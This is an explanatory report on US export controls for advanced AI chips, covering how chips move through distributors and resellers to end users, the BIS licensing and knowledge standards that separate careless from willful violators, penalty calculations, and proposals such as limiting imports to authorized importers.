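# Enforcing Export Controls on Advanced Chips Against Careless and Willful Violators

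## How advanced chips are sold, controlled and diverted

Export controls on advanced chips are government rules on which foreign buyers may have the processors that train and run large AI systems. The United States has the most extensive rules, aimed mainly at China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Its job is hard partly because chip designers often do not deal directly with the organizations that use their chips. The chips pass through server makers, distributors and resellers, many of them outside the United States, and any of these companies may break the rules, some by accident and some for profit. People disagree about how BIS should treat careless and willful violators, and in particular about whether it should bar risky resellers from the trade or keep them in it with training and supervision.

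### From Nvidia to the end user

A server with eight Nvidia chips can have had four owners, quite possibly in four countries, by the time anyone switches it on. Nvidia designs the chips in California, and TSMC, a contract manufacturer, makes them in Taiwan. A server maker such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo builds the chips into a server, which it may then sell to a distributor, a large wholesaler that holds stock and ships it. The distributor sells the server to a reseller, often a small local firm, and the reseller sells it to the end user, which might be a university, a company or a data center operator.

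*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) names Arrow Electronics, Ingram Micro and TD Synnex as the main distributors of advanced chips and puts the number of large distributors at no more than a handful. These distributors supply a far greater number of smaller resellers around the world. An enforcement agency can know every large distributor by name, but it can't keep track of the resellers nearly as well.

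Plenty of chips take a shorter path. In its filing for fiscal 2026, Nvidia lists among its direct customers not only distributors and server makers but also cloud providers, AI model makers and system integrators (firms that assemble computing systems for clients). Leaving the integrators aside, there are four main routes to an end user:

1. Nvidia sells directly to the end user, typically a large cloud company or AI developer.
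2. Nvidia sells to a server maker, which sells the finished server to the end user.
3. Nvidia sells to a distributor, which sells to a reseller, which sells to the end user.
4. Nvidia sells to a server maker, whose servers then pass through a distributor and a reseller.

The routes that end in a reseller look the most exposed to diversion, which means moving a controlled chip to a place, user or use that the rules forbid. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, an early study, Grunewald and Aird (2023) described two ways smugglers could buy large numbers of chips. They could set up many shell companies that each place small orders with distributors, or a few cloud businesses with real customers that order in bulk from Nvidia or a server maker and send much of the hardware on to China. Bulk buying yields more chips per seller, but sellers vet bulk buyers more strictly. A small order through a reseller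 attracts less attention, and nobody further up the supply chain has to meet the buyer.

The server makers' own sales are also at risk. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, one of them an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, a case that Avellar and Grunewald discuss. Nvidia's direct sales to well-known cloud companies are probably the least exposed, if only because the buyer is easy to identify and has a lot to lose.

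### What needs a license

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods and gives each type a classification number. For AI chips, the classification depends largely on how much computation the chip can do and how densely that computing power is packed.

Items on the list can still be sold, but some sales need a license, which is BIS's permission for a transaction. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* that whether a sale needs one depends on the item's classification, destination, end user and end use. To get a license, the seller submits an application naming the goods, the quantity and the end user, and BIS approves it, refuses it or attaches conditions. For some destinations BIS starts from a presumption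 of approval or denial, and for others it decides case by case.

A seller needs a license to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the chips will be located. A seller could therefore ship a server to a German company without a license but need one to ship the same server to the German subsidiary of a Chinese company. BIS reminded exporters of this rule in May 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

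BIS also publishes lists of particular end users, the best known of which is the Entity List. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), it names foreign persons and organizations that are or may be involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, and sellers need a license to send them controlled goods. The Military End User list works similarly for firms with military ties. Sellers screen buyers' names against these lists, usually with software.

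Name screening is easy to evade because anyone can register a new company. BIS tried to narrow this gap in September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, written to extend the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed parties. It suspended the rule that November during trade talks with China, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension through January 10, 2027. For advanced chips, the headquarters rule covers many of the same companies, since many listed firms are Chinese, but it helps only if the seller finds out who the parent is.

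### Why the rules bind a foreign reseller

Many countries control goods only as they leave their own territory. American controls go further. "To put it simply, the law follows the goods," wrote the U.S. Departments of Commerce, the Treasury, and Justice in their *Tri-Seal Compliance Note* (2024). The EAR apply to the first export, to a reexport from one foreign country to another, and to a transfer from one party to another inside a foreign country. ("Export" covers all three from here on.)

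The departments give the example of an American exporter that ships an item to a distributor in the United Arab Emirates and asks the distributor to send it on to a customer in Iran. US law treats this as a reexport to Iran, and both firms could be liable. A foreign firm generally also needs a license to send goods from its own warehouse to a third country if sending them there from the United States would have required one.

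The chips in the server came from a factory in Taiwan and may never have entered the United States, but they fall under the EAR because of a provision called the foreign direct product rule. It covers certain foreign-made goods if their makers used American technology, software or production equipment, and chip factories worldwide depend on American equipment. The version for advanced computing chips applies whatever the destination, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept that worldwide scope in its latest rewrite.

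So if a reseller in Kuala Lumpur buys the server from a distributor in Singapore and sells it to a customer across town, the sale counts as an export under American law. If the reseller breaks the rules, BIS can fine it or issue an order cutting it off from American goods. Criminal punishment is harder, since the Justice Department must indict the people responsible and then get custody of them, usually by extradition. Finding the violation may be harder still. Avellar and Grunewald think tracking chips after a foreign company has bought them may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, because it requires access to company records and perhaps inspections abroad.

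### The rules from October 2022 to November 2026

BIS issued the first of the current chip controls in October 2022, covering sales to China of Nvidia's A100, the faster H100 and similar chips, and added Macau in January 2023. In October 2023 it extended them to the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to fall just under the first limits. It added high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, in December 2024. In January 2025 it published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries, and a separate rule on the checks that chip manufacturers must make. In April 2025 it required a license for Nvidia's H20, another chip made for China, and by August it had approved H20 sales. It announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the Diffusion Rule. In January 2026 it began reviewing license applications for some chips for China case by case, instead of presuming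 denial. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, formally removed the Diffusion Rule, restricted chips for data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and required licenses for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

### What diversion looks like

In most known schemes, a front company places the order, posing as the real buyer to hide who will receive the goods. It names a destination country where the sale raises no difficulty and supplies matching paperwork. After the goods leave the seller, they move on to China.

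The law firm Morrison Foerster summarizes three prosecutions from 2025 that fit this outline. In August, prosecutors charged two people who ran a California company, ALX Solutions, with sending chips to China through freight forwarders (firms that arrange shipping) in Singapore and Malaysia. The company was founded 20 days after BIS began to require licenses for the chips. In November, prosecutors charged four people with buying chips through Janford Realtor, a Florida company with no legitimate role in the chip industry, and with faking contracts for end users in Malaysia and Thailand. The largest case, Operation Gatekeeper, became public in December and involved at least $160 million worth of chips exported, or nearly exported, to mainland China and Hong Kong. Prosecutors say the network used straw purchasers and claimed that its customers were in the United States, Taiwan or Thailand.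 One defendant in that case had pleaded guilty when the firm wrote its summary, and much of the rest was still allegation.

Prosecutors bring criminal charges only where they think they can prove intent, so indictments overrepresent deliberate diversion. Trade records are less skewed toward deliberate cases. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found Chinese universities and research institutes obtaining restricted chips as part of much larger equipment contracts, through companies with no evident credentials. But customs records show only a shipment's route and declared value, not what the seller knew or could easily have found out.

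### Why each seller checks only the next buyer

A server maker that sells to a distributor will normally check the distributor but not its resellers, let alone their customers. Part of the reason is legal. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, the agency's standing guidance on how well a seller must know its customer, ties the duty to inquire to "red flags", circumstances suggesting that goods may be headed for a forbidden place, user or use. Examples include a customer with little business history and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. A seller that comes across a red flag must inquire, and must hold off if the answers do not settle the matter. If it sees no red flags, it may generally take the customer's word and has no duty to "go behind" it.

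BIS do set a limit to this. A firm may not "self-blind", for instance by telling its sales staff to steer customers away from the subject of end use. The prohibition concerns information that would reach the firm in the normal course of business, though, and a server maker does not in the normal course of business learn much about a reseller's customers. If the server later turns up in China, the server maker is not responsible under the present rules unless it had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert it. (That term takes in more than certainty, and its exact reach decides a good many cases.)

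However, the BIS guidance lists uncertainty about an order's ultimate owner or user as a red flag. One example is manufacturing equipment going to a distributor when the supplier would usually install it for a known customer. The flag applies particularly to goods whose end user the seller would typically know, and BIS includes advanced computing items among them. Read strictly, this means a server maker shipping AI servers to a distributor should ask who will finally receive them. But the wording also leaves room for the server maker to reply that it uses distributors so that it doesn't have to find each customer itself, and therefore wouldn't typically know the end user.

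Business habits have the same effect as the law. Each firm has a contract with the next firm in the chain, takes payment from it, and has no right to inspect the books of anyone beyond it. A reseller also has good reason to keep its customer list from a supplier that might approach those customers directly. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that following the full paper trail of every chip would not be feasible, and that document checks serve mainly to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not themselves selling to forbidden buyers.

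Suppose the server with eight chips turns up in a data center in Shenzhen. The server maker had vetted its distributor properly and had no reason for suspicion. The reseller had asked no questions when a company only a few months old, with no visible use for such a machine, ordered it and had a third party pay. That company was a front, and its owner knew from the start where the server was going. An honest firm, a careless one and a criminal one had all handled the same illegal shipment. If the reseller had instead been in on the scheme and only pretended to be careless, the invoices and shipping papers that reached BIS might have been identical.

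## What separates a mistake from willful evasion in law

American law distinguishes honest, careless and criminal firms mainly by what they knew, but the degree of fault it requires depends on the violation. BIS can fine a company for an unlicensed export without showing that anyone was at fault. For some other violations, it must show knowledge, which includes deliberate ignorance. Prosecutors can win a conviction only if the violation was willful.

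### Which violations require fault

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lists the offenses in its *Penalties* section (50 U.S.C. 4819). The broadest provision bars "any conduct prohibited by or contrary to" the statute or the EAR. It does not mention what the violator knew, so a company can violate it by accident, a standard lawyers call strict liability. BIS can impose administrative penalties "when there is no willful intent" (BIS 2016), so it can act in many more situations than a criminal prosecutor can.

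In its penalty guidelines, BIS describes an exporter who misclassifies a product by honest mistake and ships it without the required license. The exporter's filing with the government then contains the wrong classification number and an incorrect claim that no license was necessary. That makes three violations of section 764.2 of the EAR, one unlicensed export and two false statements, even though the exporter didn't mean to mislead anyone. BIS would generally treat them as one related error when deciding what to charge.

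| Conduct | Fault the statute requires for a civil penalty |
|---|---|
| Exporting without a required license, or otherwise breaking the EAR | None |
| Causing, aiding or permitting someone else's violation | None stated |
| Making a false or misleading statement to officials | None stated |
| Failing to keep required records | None |
| Selling, moving, financing or servicing an item connected with a violation | Knowledge of the violation |
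| Acting to evade the rules | Intent to evade |

Anyone who does one of these things willfully also commits a crime.

Some license requirements depend on what the seller knows. Under the November 2026 rule on data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, a seller needs a license only if it has "knowledge" of that use. The older rule on buyers with a Chinese parent has no such condition, so a seller who mistakes a Chinese company's German subsidiary for a German-owned firm still breaks the rule by shipping to it without a license.

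Diversion through a reseller brings both kinds of rule into play. If a Malaysian reseller sends servers to China without a license, the reseller is liable whatever it knew. The server maker, by contrast, answers for the onward shipment only if it had knowledge of the plan. (Congress also banned "causing" or "permitting" a violation without mentioning knowledge, so BIS could perhaps argue for a wider reading.)

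### What counts as knowledge

In section 772.1 of the EAR, BIS defines knowledge to include both certainty about a fact and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or "willful avoidance of facts". Carlson and Huneke put this definition at the center of their case for tougher enforcement in *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)*.

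Willful avoidance, which lawyers usually call willful blindness, is a way of proving knowledge under the EAR, not a separate offense. A sales manager who suspects that servers are going to Shenzhen and tells the staff not to ask is in much the same position as one who asked and learned that they were.

Carelessness alone should fall short of this. A clerk who overlooks a suspicious address is not aware of a high probability that anything is wrong. BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard and replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not", while offering exporters a safe harbor from liability. Under that test, the clerk's employer could have had knowledge simply because a reasonable person would have noticed the address. The definition in force still has the old wording.

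However, the same definition treats "reason to know" as a variant of "know", and in ordinary English a person can have reason to know something without realizing it. Much of the current argument about careless sellers is about how broadly BIS can interpret that phrase.

### Willful violations and the maximum penalties

Knowledge concerns the facts of a sale, while willfulness also concerns the law. BIS asks in its guidelines whether the violator acted "with the knowledge that such action would constitute a violation of U.S. law". Suppose a reseller in Kuala Lumpur knows that its customer will send the servers to Shenzhen but believes that American rules don't bind a Malaysian company. The reseller has knowledge, and BIS can fine it, but a prosecutor would have trouble showing that the violation was willful.

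Forged contracts and fake end users matter so much in smuggling cases partly because people who think a sale is legal rarely bother to hide it. BIS counts deliberate concealment among the signs of willfulness.

People disagree about how hard willfulness is to prove. In January 2024 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee issued a report claiming that the standard was nearly impossible to meet and that cases therefore often ended in administrative penalties. Carlson and Huneke (2024), in *A Fresh Look at the "Willful" Intent Standard for Criminal Liability*, called this a myth. The guilty pleas since then support their view, at least where the defendants left a trail of false paperwork. The pleas are weaker evidence for cases in which a seller took the order but said nothing and wrote nothing down.

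A willful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. A convicted violator also forfeits the goods and the gross proceeds of the sale. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to BIS's *Penalties* page. For any sale above $187,237, including a big order of AI servers, the maximum is therefore twice the transaction value.

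The fixed sum dates from January 2025 and would normally have risen with inflation a year later. But the government shutdown left no consumer price figure for October 2025 on which to base an increase, and the White House budget office (OMB) cancelled it in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* lists export control penalties among those affected. Congress may still raise the maximum. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, published in September 2026, notes pending legislation that could increase fines.

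### How BIS arrives at a penalty

BIS rarely has to impose the maximum penalty. It settles many of its cases, using a method set out in its guidelines in Supplement No. 1 to part 766 of the EAR. The current text comes from a final rule by BIS (2024) that took effect that September.

The enforcement office first decides whether the case calls for a fine. BIS accepts that many apparent violations involve "no more than simple negligence or carelessness". If there are no aggravating factors, it often closes such cases with no action or a warning letter.

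If a fine seems appropriate, the office's director decides whether the case is "egregious", meaning a particularly serious violation that needs a strong response. The director gives most weight to willfulness or recklessness, to how much the violator (especially its managers) knew about the conduct, and to the harm done to the purposes of the controls. Harm doesn't depend on fault, because a server is as useful to a Chinese military laboratory whether its seller broke the rules deliberately or carelessly. A careless seller of AI chips can therefore start with one of the most heavily weighted factors against it.

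The office then looks at how it learned of the violation. A voluntary self-disclosure, which is a report the violator makes on its own initiative, halves the ceiling on the base penalty. This gives four possible ceilings, shown here with the amounts for a single violation on a $3 million sale:

| | Violator disclosed it | BIS learned of it another way |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Half the transaction value: $1.5 million | The transaction value: $3 million |
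| Egregious | Half the statutory maximum: $3 million | The statutory maximum: $6 million |

Two of the cells are always equal for large sales, because half of twice the sale's value is the value itself. A smuggler who confesses therefore faces the same ceiling on the base penalty as a careless seller who keeps quiet and gets caught.

Finally, the office adjusts the base amount up or down, though never past the statutory maximum. Willfulness, awareness and harm count again as aggravating factors. The violator's size, experience and record can count either way, and so can the quality of its compliance program at the time of the violation. Fixing the problem promptly and cooperating exceptionally well reduce the penalty, as does showing that BIS would probably have granted a license had the seller asked for one. That argument was hopeless for most advanced chips bound for China while BIS presumed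 denial, but its move to case-by-case review of some chips in January 2026 may have made it plausible for a few violators.

The 2024 rule made the guidelines harsher by removing caps on the penalties and making nondisclosure an aggravating factor, according to Alston & Bird's *BIS Powers Up Its Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines*. Removing the caps matters most for large transactions, which AI server orders tend to be. The nondisclosure factor applies only when a firm finds a significant violation and deliberately doesn't report it, so it doesn't apply to a firm that never looked for violations. The rule also set up separate tracks for minor and significant disclosures.

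If the fine always equaled the base ceiling, which is a crude assumption, the careless seller with the $3 million order would pay $1.5 million if it disclosed the violation and $3 million if it stayed silent and was caught. Silence would then have the lower expected cost unless the chance of getting caught exceeded one half. The true threshold is probably lower, since BIS often lets minor disclosed violations go without a fine and adds to the penalty for deliberate silence. But a seller whose servers have vanished into a chain of foreign resellers may well think it is unlikely to be caught.

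Disclosure doesn't guarantee leniency either. BIS fined the engineering firm Exyte even though it had disclosed its violations. The law firm Troutman infers that when a case involves a major policy concern, such as semiconductors or the Entity List, BIS will still penalize firms that come forward, particularly if their compliance programs were weak. Troutman expects that more companies may handle violations internally if BIS penalizes disclosing firms more aggressively.

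### How the May 2025 guidance undercuts a plea of ignorance

On May 13, 2025, BIS published a list of red flags and recommended checks written for sellers of AI chips. In its standing guidance, Supplement No. 3 to part 732, BIS defines red flags only in general terms, as "abnormal circumstances in a transaction". The 2025 list is much more specific. It includes:

- a customer that received no advanced chips before October 2022, or whose purchases rose sharply afterward;
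- a customer with little or no presence online, or an address that turns out to be a home, a law office or a shipping company;
- an unknown delivery or installation address;
- a customer whose headquarters, or whose parent's headquarters, the seller can't determine;
- a data center that can't confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers.

Several of these flags are gaps in the seller's knowledge. An unknown installation address, for example, is now a red flag in itself, which weakens the server maker's reply that it sells through distributors and wouldn't typically know the final user. A seller who says "we had no idea where they were going" comes close to admitting that it saw a red flag.

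BIS also recommended that sellers check every new customer, even when nothing looks wrong. According to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*, the recommended checks are looking up when the customer was incorporated, obtaining a detailed certification of the end user and intended use, and getting a written statement from the data center, independently verified if possible. These checks go well beyond the general principle that a seller who sees no red flags may rely on what the customer says.

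The new list of red flags is detailed, but it is only guidance and did not amend the definition of knowledge. BIS has said that its standing guidance "does not change or interpret the EAR". A red flag also does not prove diversion. For example, many honest AI companies bought their first advanced chips after October 2022 because they did not need them earlier.

The published list does make it easier to show that there were warning signs and that the violator had notice, both of which penalty officials consider. BIS repeated in a companion document, the *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), that sellers may not "self-blind". The statement deals with companies that rent out computing power for Chinese AI training, and Miller & Chevalier think it may let BIS impute knowledge in some cases.

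### How far "high probability" reaches

Carlson and Huneke, a compliance consultant and a lawyer, argue that BIS has long had a stronger legal tool against careless and evasive companies than it has used. The "high probability" wording has been in the EAR since 1996 and in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials, since 1988. Prosecutors have built cases under the bribery law on circumstantial evidence. In one case, they did not need to show that the defendant had seen a bribe paid. He knew that corruption was pervasive in a country, that its privatizations were especially prone to it, and that the press had accused his business partner of it. He had also put shell companies between himself and the partner.

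BIS has repeatedly told companies which circumstances suggest evasion. Carlson and Huneke argue that a company that sees those circumstances and ships anyway is aware of a high probability of a violation, and that the law treats this awareness as knowledge. They think the company can safely make the sale only after checks establish that evasion will not happen. They would ask a seller what it really thought was happening.

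Their advice also helps sell their services, but BIS has since moved toward their position. In August 2024 it reached its first corporate settlement citing the high-probability standard, with a $5.8 million penalty, according to *U.S. Senate Staff Report Calls for "High Probability" Export Controls Enforcement*, published by Huneke's own firm, Hughes Hubbard. BIS used the language again in a penalty against the chipmaker Alpha and Omega. In mid-July 2025, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Could Soon Make More Use of High-Probability Knowledge Standard, Advisers Say* (2025) reported Huneke's view that BIS was preparing for its next steps.

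Two weeks later, Cadence Design Systems, which sells software and hardware for designing chips, agreed to a $140 million resolution and pleaded guilty in the criminal part of the case. Carlson (2025) reviews the evidence in *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties*. A Chinese military university had been on the Entity List since 2015, and Cadence kept selling to a customer that was really the university under another name. The customer's address closely matched one on the campus. Cadence's sales staff in China wrote to the customer's employees at university email addresses, technicians installed hardware at university sites, and finance staff could not find a website or credit history for the customer.

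The government did not allege that Cadence's one-person compliance team knew any of this. It didn't have to, because courts allow prosecutors to combine what different employees know and attribute the total to the company. Prosecutors can't combine intent in the same way, so this method can establish knowledge but not willfulness. Asking the customer for a letter of assurance did not help Cadence either.

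BIS's settlement said that Cadence had "reason to know" who the customer was, or was aware of circumstances that "should have prompted further due diligence". The second phrase comes close to describing negligence. Staff of a Senate subcommittee had asked for something similar in December 2024. *Clarity Amid Trade Compliance Confusion* reports that they wanted BIS to charge companies with "knowing" violations when they fail to investigate red flags sufficiently and a violation follows. Much of what people ordinarily call carelessness would then count as knowledge.

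One objection is that a seller can't consciously disregard facts it never learned, and most sellers can't learn as much about their customers as Cadence could. Cadence's employees had met the customer and been to its buildings, but a server maker that sells to a distributor has usually never heard of the company that buys from the distributor's reseller. Even the paperwork it can obtain may mislead it, since, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, people can forge documents and hide who owns a company.

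Another difficulty is whether diversion has to be probable for a particular item or only across a seller's orders. A server maker might fill 100 orders through resellers, each with a 5% chance of diversion. The chance that at least one is diverted is over 99%, and the server maker may be well aware of this. But the statute bars dealing in an item with knowledge of a violation "in connection with the item", and the chance for any particular item is only 5%. On the natural reading, knowing that some order will almost certainly be diverted does not count as knowing that a particular one will be.

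I think this reply works for a seller's first sale to a distant buyer and gets weaker with each later one, as support requests arrive from odd places, journalists publish photographs, and a reseller orders far more than its local market could use. Carlson has argued on the NYU Compliance & Enforcement Blog that the greatest compliance risks now lie in explaining and defending relationships with distributors and resellers after reports of diversion. A seller that has had such a report about a reseller and fills that reseller's next order without asking questions looks a lot more like Cadence. Still, a company can settle without any court approving BIS's reading of "reason to know." Carlson and Huneke accept that companies might challenge the theory successfully, after a long and expensive fight.

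### One order, four sellers

Suppose an American server maker sold $3 million of AI servers to a Malaysian reseller in September 2026, when an ordinary sale to Malaysia needed no license. The reseller sold them to a front company, which sent them to China. The front company is liable whatever the server maker did, but the server maker's own legal position depends on how it behaved.

**The server maker checked properly.** It identified the end user, confirmed that the data center existed and had enough power, and resolved everything that looked odd, but the front company still deceived it. Because it lacked knowledge, it did not commit a violation through the onward shipment, and there is no base penalty to compute. Once it learns where the servers are, though, it can't repair or update them without authorization, because that would be servicing an item with knowledge of a violation.

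**The server maker missed a red flag.** The end user was four months old and had no website, and nobody at the server maker followed up. If the staff failed to notice, the company can plausibly argue that it was never aware of a high probability of diversion and owes nothing. If a salesperson noticed and went ahead anyway, or if BIS persuades a judge that "reason to know" covers the oversight, there is a violation. The base penalty for a non-egregious case is up to $3 million, or $1.5 million with self-disclosure. BIS could double those figures by calling the case egregious, given the harm and the warning signs.

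**The server maker told its staff not to ask.** This is willful avoidance of facts, so BIS can treat the company as having knowledge. The case is probably also egregious, because when BIS judges awareness, it considers whether a company designed a business process to avoid finding out, and this instruction is a very clear example. The base penalty is up to $6 million, or $3 million if the company reports itself. Prosecutors might also bring charges if they could show that the manager who gave the instruction knew the sales were illegal.

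In this case, the server maker's managers knew that the servers were going to China and invented a Malaysian customer to hide it. The civil penalties are the same as for the firm that told its staff not to ask, because the civil scale goes no higher. The difference is in the criminal law. On one count, the company faces a fine of up to $1 million and forfeiture of $3 million in proceeds, and the managers face up to 20 years in prison. Including the maximum civil penalty, the company could lose $10 million on a $3 million sale.

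If the server maker had split the order into thirty shipments of $100,000 to avoid attention, and BIS had charged each as a separate violation, the fixed sum of $374,474 would apply to each one. The civil maximum would rise from $6 million to about $11.2 million.

The answers change for sales made since BIS's license requirement for Malaysia took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement excludes buyers or end users with a US headquarters or a US parent, subject to a reporting duty. A server maker that ships to the Malaysian reseller without a license therefore breaks the rules as soon as it exports the servers, whatever it knew and wherever they end up. Even an honest seller that didn't know about the requirement would face a base penalty of up to $3 million, or half that if it reported the violation itself. A seller has to name the end user to BIS to get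 a license, so a seller that invents a customer now has to lie directly to the agency.

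## The case for excluding risky resellers

In all four versions of that sale, a small Malaysian reseller received the servers, which ended up in China. One remedy is to stop selling to firms like it. A reseller that never receives the chips can't divert them, and nobody has to work out afterward whether it acted carelessly or deliberately.

### Why fines barely deter a small reseller

Small foreign resellers are hard to track, and their owners are hard to extradite. American officials generally can't inspect a foreign warehouse without the host government's consent, and BIS may have to collect its fine from a company with few assets.

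Fines are a weak deterrent for a reseller with few assets. Suppose the owner has $200,000 in the company, and a smuggler offers an extra $300,000 for a $3 million order. The maximum civil penalty is $6 million. A company that could pay this in full would lose money on average from such deals if the chance of getting caught were above 5%. The small reseller can't lose more than the $500,000 it holds after the deal, so the deal is profitable on average unless the chance of getting caught is above 60%. If the owner takes the money out before BIS investigates, the deal is profitable even if the company is certain to be caught. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Raising the maximum penalty would not change its incentives, because it already can't pay the current maximum.

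Prison would be a better deterrent, but only for an owner whom American prosecutors can reach. BIS can also bar the reseller from buying American goods, though the owner can then register another company.

A large cloud company, by contrast, has buildings and customers and will want next year's chips, so losing its supply could cost it far more than a fine. The main reason to sell only to vetted buyers is that they have something to lose.

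Refusing a buyer in advance is also easier than punishing a seller later. Officials can refuse a buyer if they decide the risk is too high, but to penalize a server maker for what its reseller did, BIS needs evidence of what the company's staff knew about a particular sale. Officials will turn away some honest firms, though fewer if they screen well.

### Authorized importers

Erich Grunewald, a co-author of both *AI chip smuggling into China* and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, has proposed allowing only authorized importers to bring in advanced chips, except in small orders. The importers would keep the chips and rent out computing power, so most customers would use the hardware without possessing it. Grunewald claims that this system would largely end smuggling.

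Under this system, the front company in Kuala Lumpur could not buy $3 million of servers from a reseller. It would have to rent servers from an importer and use them remotely. Inspectors could concentrate on a known set of data centers and check whether the chips were still there. The front company might still run a Chinese client's work on the rented servers, so the system would need separate rules for remote access.

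The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has already tried approving buyers in advance. In a 2024 rule, it extended its Validated End User program to data centers in certain countries, so that sellers could ship advanced chips quickly to "preapproved trusted end users". Grunewald's proposal would also close most of the other routes for buying the chips.

The exclusion's effect on smuggling depends heavily on the size of the small-order exemption. The 50 shipments that C4ADS traced to Hong Kong and mainland China were worth $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each. An exemption for orders up to $300,000 would have let the average shipment through. Operation Gatekeeper involved at least $160 million of chips, which a network could split into about 530 orders of $300,000. With a $50,000 limit, it would need 3,200 orders, and each would give a seller another chance to notice something suspicious.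 But an eight-chip server costs much more than $50,000, so a university department buying just one would also have to go through an importer.

Megaspeed is a harder test for the proposal because the Singapore company already did what an authorized importer would do. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*, it rented out computing power and was one of Nvidia's biggest customers. Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that the company allegedly funneled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chip shipments to Chinese firms through its regional subsidiaries. That is nearly fifty times the value of the chips in Operation Gatekeeper. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department is still investigating.

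The allegation covers more than ordinary smuggling, because a foreign data center could generally rent chips to Chinese companies until November 2026. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS had held since 2009 that providing cloud computing was not subject to the EAR. However, Indonesian officials who raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary found unused server racks with the processors missing, which suggests that nobody ever installed the chips there. Grunewald and Aird had warned in 2023 about cloud businesses that order in bulk and send hardware on to China.

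Defenders of authorized importers can answer that Megaspeed was a big buyer that faced no continuing inspection. Authorization could require importers to let officials count their chips, and BIS could stop the next shipment if any were missing. This seems right, but it changes the proposal's main selling point. Choosing reputable importers would not be enough to end bulk smuggling, since Nvidia had accepted Megaspeed as an official partner, so someone would have to keep checking the importers.

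### The rule of November 2026

BIS took a different approach to risky buyers in its November 2026 rule, which requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS explained in the Federal Register that the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It also warned that the computing power could support activities such as weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

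The choice of countries fits the known cases fairly well, since Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand all appear in the 2025 prosecutions. India, which C4ADS identified as a route, is not among the five. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

Chips going to a company with a US headquarters or parent are exempt from this requirement, but whoever exports or transfers them must report to BIS, as Morrison Foerster explains. The exemption depends on who ends up with the chips, so on a natural reading a Malaysian reseller could supply an American cloud company's data center in Johor without a license but would need one to supply a Malaysian university. The rule therefore restricts resellers mainly by limiting which customers they can supply without a license, and does not bar them from the trade.

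BIS separately requires a license when a seller knows that chips will go to a data center anywhere that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is about the computing power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips, and BIS will review applications case by case.

The politics of the rule were unusual. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the Commerce Department as "scrambling" to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling. The rule is therefore weak evidence that BIS's enforcement staff compared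 the alternatives and preferred this one, though this doesn't make the five countries a bad choice.

### Country, type of company or name

The United States now excludes buyers in several ways at once, and they fail differently.

| Basis for exclusion | Example | What the seller has to find out | Likely way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | License requirement for the five countries | Where the chips are going and who will have them | Order through a country with no such requirement, or invent an American customer |
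| Type of company | License requirement for firms with a Chinese parent | Who ultimately owns the buyer | Hide the owner |
| Name | Entity List | Whether the buyer is on the list | Register a new company |
| Lack of approval | Grunewald's authorized importers | Whether the buyer has authorization | Corrupt an approved buyer, or split orders |

A country rule is the easiest for an honest seller to follow, since a shipping address is hard to overlook. It is also the crudest, because it treats a hospital in Bangkok and a month-old trading company as equally suspect until BIS reviews their applications.

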